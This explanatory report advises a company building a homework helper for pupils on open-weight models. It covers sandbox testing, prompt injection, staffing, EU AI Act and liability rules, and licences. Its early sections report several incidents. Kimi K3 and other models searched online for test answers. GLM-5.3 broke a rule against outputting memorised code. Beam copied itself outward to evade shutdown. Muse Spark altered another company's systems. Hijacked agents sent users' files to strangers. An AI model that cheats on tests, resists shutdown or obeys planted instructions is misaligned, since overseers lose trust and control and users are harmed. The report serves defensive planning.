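A sandbox is an isolated environment in which software can run without reaching other systems. In August 2026, the company Frontier Security reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had reached the internet from inside one. Ticong (2026) explains in *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* that Frontier was testing the model's skill at defensive security tasks. Kimi K3 found that it could reach the code-sharing site GitHub, downloaded the test's public files and searched them for the answers.

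The sandbox blocked most websites, but 每日经济新闻's Chinese-language article *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026) reports that it permitted a list of sites for maintaining software packages, including GitHub. Whoever permitted GitHub had a good reason but had not considered what else an agent could do there.

Frontier and the UK AI Security Institute, which makes the free testing software Frontier used, disagreed about the cause. Frontier admitted a leak but argued that Kimi K3's use of it suggested weak internal guardrails. The institute called Frontier's claims "inaccurate and irresponsible" and pointed out that users are responsible for configuring the software. The case is stronger evidence of a faulty sandbox than of disobedience, because Ticong reports that Frontier expected the sandbox to prevent outside access but mentions no instruction telling the model to stay offline.

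Closed-weight models show this behaviour too. In its security tests, CAISI found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge by finding the answer online, and one in which o3 did. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that every model the UK institute tested tried to cheat on its cybersecurity tests at least some of the time.

Specialists can also get isolation wrong. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes how Meta's closed Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet because the testing company Irregular had misconfigured its environment. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Kimi K3 did no such damage, but a recipient with a similar gap in its network might not avoid it.

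The Next Web's *China’s Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026) reports that Frontier advises blocking network access by default, permitting as few connections as possible, and checking what the model did as well as its final answer. The homework company should also test the sandbox from inside, with the same tools the helper will have. If the helper needs a software package, an engineer can install it in advance instead of giving the model access to a whole website.

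### GLM-5.3 and ignored instructions

Irregular's tests of GLM-5.3 are better evidence about obedience, because the model had a clear rule to follow. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the researchers told the model not to output code it had memorised, but it repeatedly did so and used the code to reach correct answers. Someone grading only those answers would have concluded that the model was doing well.

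Without a failure rate or matching results for other models, the finding can't show whether GLM-5.3 breaks rules more often than its rivals. A rule about memorised code is unusual, and the model might follow simpler rules more reliably. Still, Irregular's advice to test how well a model keeps to restrictions before giving it more access would take the homework company little work. It could add to its test suite a few dozen tasks in which breaking a rule is the easiest way to succeed.

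Beam's results suggest that a model may break a rule it recognises. In one simulated scenario, Beam learned that it would be shut down before it could finish a job, and began copying itself to an outside workspace so the copy could finish the job. In its reasoning, it usually acknowledged that this was not allowed. Reading an agent's reasoning can therefore give useful warning, but blocking the connection would have stopped the copying even if no one was reading.

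### Instructions hidden in documents and web pages

A worksheet or web page can contain hidden instructions meant to hijack the agent that reads it, an attack called prompt injection. The attacker needs no account with the service, so banning users does not prevent these attacks.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public comparison of 13 models. In a competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack the models, and 8,648 succeeded. In most scenarios, an attack counted as a success only if the agent took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final answer. Every model failed at least once. The attack success rate was 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, 4.8% for the open-weight Kimi K2 and 8.5% for Google's closed Gemini 2.5 Pro.

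The researchers then reran a selection of up to 2,679 successful attacks on all the models and two others. The table shows some of the results:

| Model | Weights | Attacks that succeeded when rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 2.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Closed | 16% |
| Kimi K2, with reasoning | Open | 30% |
| Kimi K2, without reasoning | Open | 35% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Closed | 45% |
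| Amazon Nova 1 Premier | Closed | 51% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | Open | 53% |

Open-weight models were generally easier to hijack, but two closed models did worse than Kimi K2. The rerun also disadvantages weaker models, because most of the selected attacks had originally worked against them. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that a model's family and training affect its resistance more than its general ability does.

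CAISI has found differences just as large among open-weight models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that in 2025, agents using DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents using American frontier models. The four American models in the evaluation included the open-weight gpt-oss, so the gap may not be simply between open and hosted models. In 2026, GLM-5.2 resisted CAISI's tailored attacks better than other open-weight models, but not as well as American models with their developers' filters on. Those attacks used only one malicious task, delivered in one way.

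Even a resistant model will probably fail if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt is independent, an attacker has an even chance of success after about 14 attempts at Kimi K2's rate and about 138 at Claude Opus 4.5's. Real attackers would usually need more attempts, because the competitors could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. But CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* notes that attacks that worked on resistant models were particularly likely to work on weaker ones. Attackers could therefore reuse them against recipients who chose a weaker model.

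Dziemian and colleagues recommend designing the system so that untrusted text can't control what the agent does. The homework company could use two copies of the model. The first reads the worksheet but has no tools, and the software accepts only a subject and year group from a fixed list as its output. The second receives those two entries and can use tools, but never sees the worksheet. An instruction hidden in the worksheet could make the first copy choose the wrong subject, but it could not make the second send a message.

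This design doesn't suit every task. For example, the helper has to read an essay to comment on it. The copy that reads the essay should have no access to other pupils' work and no way to send anything except its reply to the pupil. The company should test the worst action that each set of tools would allow. In tests that CAISI added, an agent often followed hidden instructions to send all of a user's cloud files to a stranger or to write phishing emails.

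### Staff and computers for a small service

This rough staffing estimate for the homework helper uses the earlier figure of 100,000 requests a day, perhaps from 10,000 pupils. Reviewing 185 flags at two minutes each takes about six hours a day. If 20 user reports also arrive each day and take ten minutes each, the total is about nine and a half hours, or one and a half full-time jobs. With an engineer to install updates, watch the system and rerun tests, the company needs at least two and a half full-time staff, plus a child-protection specialist on call.

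The number of reviewers depends heavily on the filters. If the second check removed only half of the false alarms and left 1,085 flags a day, reviewing them would take five or six people a total of 36 hours. Staffing also depends on opening hours. Having one person on duty at all times takes 168 hours a week, more than four full-time jobs before allowing for holidays. The company could instead open the helper only when someone is available to respond to a pupil in danger.

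Memory is usually the main hardware constraint. The memory a model's weights need, in bytes, is roughly the number of parameters times the bits per weight, divided by eight. At four bits, gpt-oss-120b needs about 59 gigabytes, so it fits on one 80-gigabyte graphics processor with some room left for conversations. Beam uses only 23.4 billion parameters for each token but must keep all 501 billion in memory. At four bits, it would need about 251 gigabytes, or at least four such processors.

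The company also has to plan for its busiest hour. If a fifth of the day's requests arrive in that hour and the average answer is 400 tokens, the helper has to produce about 2,200 tokens a second. If testing shows that one server can produce 1,500, the company needs two, plus a spare in case one fails. The guard models need some capacity too. These figures depend on the software and the length of the conversations, so the company should measure them with realistic traffic before buying anything.

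### When to pay a host instead

A small service needs almost as much of this work as a large one in many areas. A school with 1,000 requests a day might have only two flags to review, but it would still need a server, someone to install security updates and a person to call when the helper fails. A managed host that supplies accounts, filters, logs and monitoring is usually the better choice for a school like this, and for any company that can't respond to an incident on the day it happens.

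Renting a model does not guarantee that these protections are present, since some hosts provide little more than the weights on a fast server. AVID's entry on Kimi K2 records that the model passed only 84 of 256 tests with hidden instructions when Together AI ran it. Before choosing a host, the school should find out:

- which filters are on by default, and whether it can test and adjust them
- whether it can stay on one version of the model, and how much notice it will get of changes
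- how long the host keeps conversations, where it stores them and who can read them
- how quickly the host reports incidents, and whether it can restore an earlier version

Self-hosting makes more sense for an organisation whose data can't leave its own systems, or one that needs a fixed version or a specialised model that no suitable host will run. It may also make sense for a security team that needs help with work that hosted models refuse. These organisations still need enough staff to operate the system safely, and a pilot with a few dozen users would show whether they have enough.

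A company can also rent the model from a host and run its own filters, logs and tool controls. This lets the homework company keep its own policy on self-harm without maintaining graphics processors. Whichever arrangement it chooses, it still has to test the finished helper and decide who will answer when a pupil asks for help, because a general-purpose host won't know the pupils or their schools.

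## Who is responsible under law and licence

If the homework helper injures a pupil in the European Union, the family will probably claim against the homework company, because it sold the helper. Regulators are likely to approach that company first too. The EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models and providers of the AI systems built on them. A provider is whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. The homework company is therefore the provider of the helper, even though someone else trained the model. It may also become the provider of the model, depending on how much it changes the weights.

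### The one-third rule for modified models

Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer who uploads a model to someone else's repository is still its provider. Someone who modifies the model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change significantly affects its generality, capabilities or systemic risk, the AI Act's term for the large-scale risks of the most capable models. The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

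Developers count this computing power in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common estimate is

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Suppose the homework company starts with an eight-billion-parameter model that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. That training took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold is about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The company then fine-tunes the whole model three times on the same 5,000 essays of 1,000 tokens each. That makes 15 million tokens and about 7.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, a millionth of the original training compute. To reach the threshold, the company would have to train the model on five trillion tokens.

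If the recipient doesn't know the original figure and can't estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk, or a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other general-purpose model. Even the lower threshold is about 46,000 times the compute of the essay training.

The rule measures the amount of training, which is a poor guide to how the training affects safety. Guo and colleagues needed only 100 harmless examples to undo most of a model's refusals. A regulator could argue that someone who removes the refusals from a model with systemic risk has significantly changed that risk, regardless of how much computing power they used. But according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, with the one-third test as the condition. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Commission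 has said that its approach may change.

A recipient that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. It also needs a copyright policy and a public summary for that data. If the original model has systemic risk, the new version counts as having it too, and the recipient must notify the Commission, evaluate and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

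A company can also become a model's provider without training anything. The Commission treats a company as the provider if it builds the model into a product it sells in the EU and the developer has clearly excluded the EU from the model's distribution and use. The company would then have to provide documentation about training it did not carry out, so it should check for territorial limits before choosing a model.

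### Limits of the open-source exemptions

Developers that release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source licence do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or give information about the model to companies that build on it. Those outside the EU do not have to appoint a representative there. All of these developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

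This exemption can leave a recipient with a lot of safety work and no legal right to the information needed to do it. But it does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. For those models, the developer must provide the full documentation, however permissive its licence.

To qualify for the exemption, the licence must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model freely. The European Commission's examples of disqualifying terms include restricting use to research and requiring extra permission above a certain number of users. Meta's Llama 4 licence requires such permission, so it probably does not qualify. A developer can also lose the exemption by charging for the model or by offering it only through its own website, with paid advertising there.

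The Act also exempts complete AI systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, put to prohibited uses or subject to the Act's transparency duties. If the homework company gave its helper away under an open licence, it would still have to make sure pupils knew they were talking to an AI.

WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order corrections and fine model providers. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as DeepSeek's R1, have until August 2027 to comply. OpenAI released gpt-oss a few days after the 2025 cutoff, so it does not get the extra time.

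### Building or changing a high-risk system

For a product builder, the purpose of the system usually matters more than the computing power behind it. The Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they are intended for certain purposes, such as evaluating what pupils have learned. A helper that explains volcanoes is probably not high-risk, but one that marks essays probably is. The Act makes an exception for some systems that only do narrow or preparatory tasks, which might cover draft marks that a teacher has to approve. To rely on this exception, the company must record its reasons before launch and register the system.

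A company that builds a high-risk helper from downloaded weights has the provider's duties from the start. Much of the testing and record-keeping it has already done would help it meet them:

| Duty for high-risk systems | Work the company can reuse |
|---|---|
| Manage risks throughout the system's life | List of users and unacceptable outcomes, with test results |
| Keep technical documentation | Record of the files, versions and changes |
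| Keep automatic logs for at least six months | Technical record of each exchange |
| Allow human oversight | Teacher approval for marks and messages |
| Ensure accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Safety tests, access controls and tests of hidden instructions |
| Monitor the system and report serious incidents | User reports and the incident procedure |

The company would also need a quality management system and a conformity assessment, a formal check that the helper meets these requirements. For education systems, the provider can do the assessment itself.

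Other recipients can take over the provider's duties later. A school does so if it puts its own name on a high-risk helper, as does a consultant who substantially modifies one. A company that turns a general chatbot into a marking tool also becomes the provider of a high-risk system. A modification is substantial if the first provider did not plan for it in the conformity assessment and it affects compliance or changes the intended purpose. A short round of fine-tuning that damages the helper's safeguards could therefore count, even though it falls far below the one-third threshold for models. In June, *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from the Brussels think tank CERRE, noted that the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification.

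The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act's rules on cooperation. When a high-risk system gets a new provider in one of these ways, the first provider must share documentation, known weaknesses and access for testing. It can avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that its system should not be turned into a high-risk one. The rule concerns complete systems, so it gives little help to someone who has received only weights.

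Another rule, which does cover models, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing what information, technical access and help the supplier will give. The rule exempts suppliers of free and open-source components other than general-purpose models. Such an agreement could give the homework company some of the information that the developer could otherwise withhold under the open-source exemption. But a company that downloads weights from a public page normally has no agreement with the developer beyond the licence, and the Omnibus does not set out what to do if the developer never replies. The Omnibus added fines for breaking this rule, so anyone planning a high-risk product has good reason to choose a developer that will sign an agreement.

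Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) dates the amendment's publication to 24 July 2026, shortly before the original high-risk deadline. These are the main dates for recipients:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Commission enforcement against model providers, and most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | The "nudification" ban, and machine-readable marking of AI output for systems on the market before August 2026 |
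| After 9 December 2026 | The new Product Liability Directive, for products newly placed on the market |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses such as education and recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices |

A helper on sale before December 2027 comes under the high-risk rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The company should not rely on this exemption if it retrains the model every term. High-risk systems intended for public authorities, which may include state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

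### The ban on "nudification" apps

"Nudification" apps turn ordinary photographs into fake nude images. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) confirms that a ban took effect on 2 December. The ban covers realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video and audio of identifiable people made without their explicit consent, as well as child sexual abuse material.

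A provider breaks the ban if it supplies an AI system intended to make such material. It can also break the ban by supplying a general image generator without adequate safeguards, if people can foreseeably and repeatedly use it to produce the material without significant technical changes. Someone who downloads an open image model, removes its filter and sells access to the result could break the ban in either way. Other users, such as businesses, break it only if they use a system in order to make the material.

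The European Parliament and Council list suitable safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters and ways to report abuse. They expect safeguards to match the state of the art and to be reasonable for the system. Corrections after reported misuse should take account of how the provider released the system, including as open source. It is unclear how this applies to open image models whose only protection is a separate filter, because switching off that filter may take one line of code, which hardly seems a significant technical change. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, so providers do not yet have a final answer.

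The ban has little effect on a text-only homework helper. If the company adds image generation, it will need to test specifically for this kind of misuse before launch. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Large fines do little against operators whom the authorities can't find. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that people in the EU could still reach nine of the ten most popular nudification sites. The ban was only a day old, too soon to judge it, but Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, had already found manipulated sexual images of eight members of the European Parliament online, all women, and noted that most of the harm occurs on small sites, often based offshore. They also wanted the ban to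 cover misuse of open-weight models. The Act's duties for users do not apply to personal, non-professional activity, so someone who makes such images at home with downloaded weights falls mainly under national criminal law.

### Product liability

The AI Act provides for fines but does not compensate an injured pupil. The new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It makes clear that software is a product, whether customers download it or use it online. The injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to psychological health.

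The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a volunteer who publishes a small model without charge is not liable under it. If the homework company builds that model into a product it sells, the company is liable for defects in the model as well as in its own code, even if it can show that the fault was already in the weights.

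It is less clear how courts will treat free weights from companies such as OpenAI or Z.ai, which also sell access to their models. Courts might decide that the release was part of a commercial business, or that weights published without training data and code are not open-source software. In either case, the developer could be liable too, as the manufacturer of a defective component. The pupil could still claim the full amount from the homework company, which would have to seek a contribution from the developer.

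A recipient that substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as a manufacturer. A manufacturer can also be liable for failing to provide a safety update while the product is under its control. A company can update a hosted helper at any time, so if it learns that its model encourages pupils to skip meals, the defence that the model met the standards of its launch date is unlikely to succeed.

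The company could argue that a harmful answer is only information, which the directive does not treat as a product. The pupil could reply that the defect is in the software that produced the answer. Courts have not yet settled this question for chatbots. They must consider the needs of a product's intended users, which favours a child who used a helper sold for children.

Good records will help the company's defence. A court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence and, if the company refuses, can presume that the helper was defective. In most countries, a manufacturer can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. The company could hardly use this defence if fine-tuning had weakened the helper's refusals, because researchers have published so much about that problem. The company should keep its test results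 and version records much longer than its pupils' conversations, because claims may arrive up to ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear.

### Rules in the United States and China

The US has no general federal law on the safety of products built from open weights, but some laws apply to the resulting services. COPPA, the federal children's privacy law, generally requires online services for children under 13 to get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal data. California's SB 243 requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. A chatbot that only helps with schoolwork is probably not a companion chatbot, but one that acts as a pupil's friend might be. Shultz and colleagues note that US rules require platforms to remove non-consensual AI-generated intimate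 images within 48 hours.

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China. The service provider is responsible for the content, even if another company trained the model. If the provider finds illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the problem (for example, by retraining the model) and report it to the authorities. The rules do not cover a company that uses a model only internally, and downloading GLM-5.3 in France does not bring a company under them.

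### What licences require

A licence is the only agreement that most recipients have with the developer. None of the licences below requires a recipient to run safety tests, add filters or monitor users in general:

| Licence | Example | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| MIT | GLM-5.3 Flash | Keep the copyright and licence notices |
| Apache 2.0 | gpt-oss | Keep notices and mark changed files |
| GLM-5.3 licence | GLM-5.3 | Similar to MIT, with a security review for some very large hosting businesses |
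| Gemma terms | ShieldGemma | Avoid listed uses and pass the restrictions on to later recipients |
| Llama 4 licence | Llama Guard 4 | Follow Meta's use policy, display "Built with Llama", and get permission above 700 million monthly users |

Use policies mainly forbid harmful uses. Meta's policy also forbids removing safety measures and requires builders to tell users about known dangers. It gives companies based mainly in the EU no rights to use Llama 4's multimodal models, which handle images as well as text. Llama Guard 4 is multimodal, so a homework company in Dublin should choose another filter or get legal advice before using it.

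According to noze, which examined the licence file, the GLM-5.3 licence follows the MIT licence almost word for word but adds one condition. It applies to businesses that let others run or fine-tune the model with meaningful control over inputs, parameters or training data. If such a business and its affiliates have revenue above $10 billion in any 12 consecutive months, it must pass a Z.ai security review before any commercial use. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to conduct it.

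The model's Hugging Face listing gives its licence only as "other" and lets anyone download the weights without approval. Z.ai therefore doesn't screen downloaders and depends on large companies to come forward. The condition excludes products in which the model powers particular features, and services that only pass requests to a model hosted elsewhere. The homework company would be exempt even if its revenue exceeded $10 billion. If it rents GLM-5.3 from a very large cloud company, it should ask whether the host has passed the review, because a licensing dispute could interrupt the service.

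The review clause probably also stops the licence from qualifying as free and open-source under the AI Act. The Commission allows proportionate safety restrictions on dangerous uses, but this clause depends on revenue and the type of business, and it lets Z.ai decide what the review covers. The clause might protect the public from an insecure host, or it might only give Z.ai some influence over large competitors. GLM-5.3 Flash has no such clause, as *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes when it reports the model's MIT licence.

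### What can be enforced

A developer can sue a company that breaks its licence, end the company's permission to use the model, or ask a platform to remove a copy. These measures work best against established businesses with a known address and something to lose. The $10 billion clause could be fairly effective, since few companies are that large and their hosting services are easy to find, but it offers no protection against a criminal with a private copy.

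Developers may never learn of a licence breach, and their legal position is uncertain. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects model weights, and a developer relying on contract law must show that the recipient accepted the terms. Uploaders have published thousands of models with their refusals removed, which suggests that bans on removing safeguards are weak in practice.

A pupil usually can't sue under the licence, because the pupil is not a party to it. The homework company can't use a licence's disclaimer to avoid a claim under the Product Liability Directive, but the disclaimer may make it harder for the company to recover money from the developer afterwards. A company that wants protection against faults in the weights would need a separate contract or insurance.

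Regulators have more power than licensors over a business that sells in the EU, since they can demand documents and order changes.

### The dispute over who should do the work

EU law already places much of the work on whoever sells the finished product. The dri.es essay *Responsibility follows control*, by the founder of the open-source web software Drupal, defends a similar principle. Developers would answer for testing and release, platforms for the origin and integrity of files, product builders for permissions and deployment, and users for deliberate misuse. For example, a model may write a command to delete a database, but the command can run only if somebody has given the system access. The product builder is usually in the best position to prevent that harm.

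But a party can have control without the knowledge to use it well. The homework company decides whether to launch its helper, yet it can't inspect the model's training data, and Z.ai published no safety results with GLM-5.3. The principle also offers little protection when someone runs a stripped model at home, because the only person in control is the one causing the harm. The essay acknowledges that release may be the last chance to prevent a catastrophe. It supports letting a government block publication given clear evidence that the model would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger.

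Srikumar and colleagues favour shared risk management along the supply chain, so that one party can catch another's mistake before it harms someone. Good documentation from the developer can also save thousands of recipients from repeating the same tests. They acknowledge, however, that each party may leave the work to another. Written agreements can reduce this problem between companies that deal with each other, but a developer has no such relationship with someone who downloads a model anonymously.

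Shultz and colleagues would extend responsibility to app stores, payment providers, hosts and domain registrars, including liability for failing to prevent abuse. This would give the authorities someone to pursue when a site's operator is anonymous. It would also make these businesses judge services they did not build, and some might refuse lawful customers to avoid the risk.

Others want stricter conditions on developers before release. MacCarthy, for instance, argues that the US government's review of AI risks should include open-weight models. The best argument for this view is that some protections are possible only before release. A recipient can't remove dangerous material from training that has already finished, or recall the weights after a worst-case test reveals a problem. The AI Act partly reflects this by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that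 risk, even if they release the weights freely.

The founder of Drupal replies that rules only the largest laboratories can satisfy would protect them from competition. A ban in one country might also lead users to switch to a model from another country. These are stronger objections to blocking releases than to requiring tests. According to the essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

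Much of the remaining disagreement is about who has to produce the evidence. The essay supports blocking a release only if the danger is clear, and in July 2026 its author had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model posed a clear danger. But few developers have published worst-case tests, so a government might well lack the evidence it needed until after the weights were public. Requiring the developers of the most capable models to run such tests and publish the results would be a reasonable compromise. It would not affect most releases, and it would give downstream companies information they can't obtain themselves, although governments would still have to agree which models to include and how much risk to accept.
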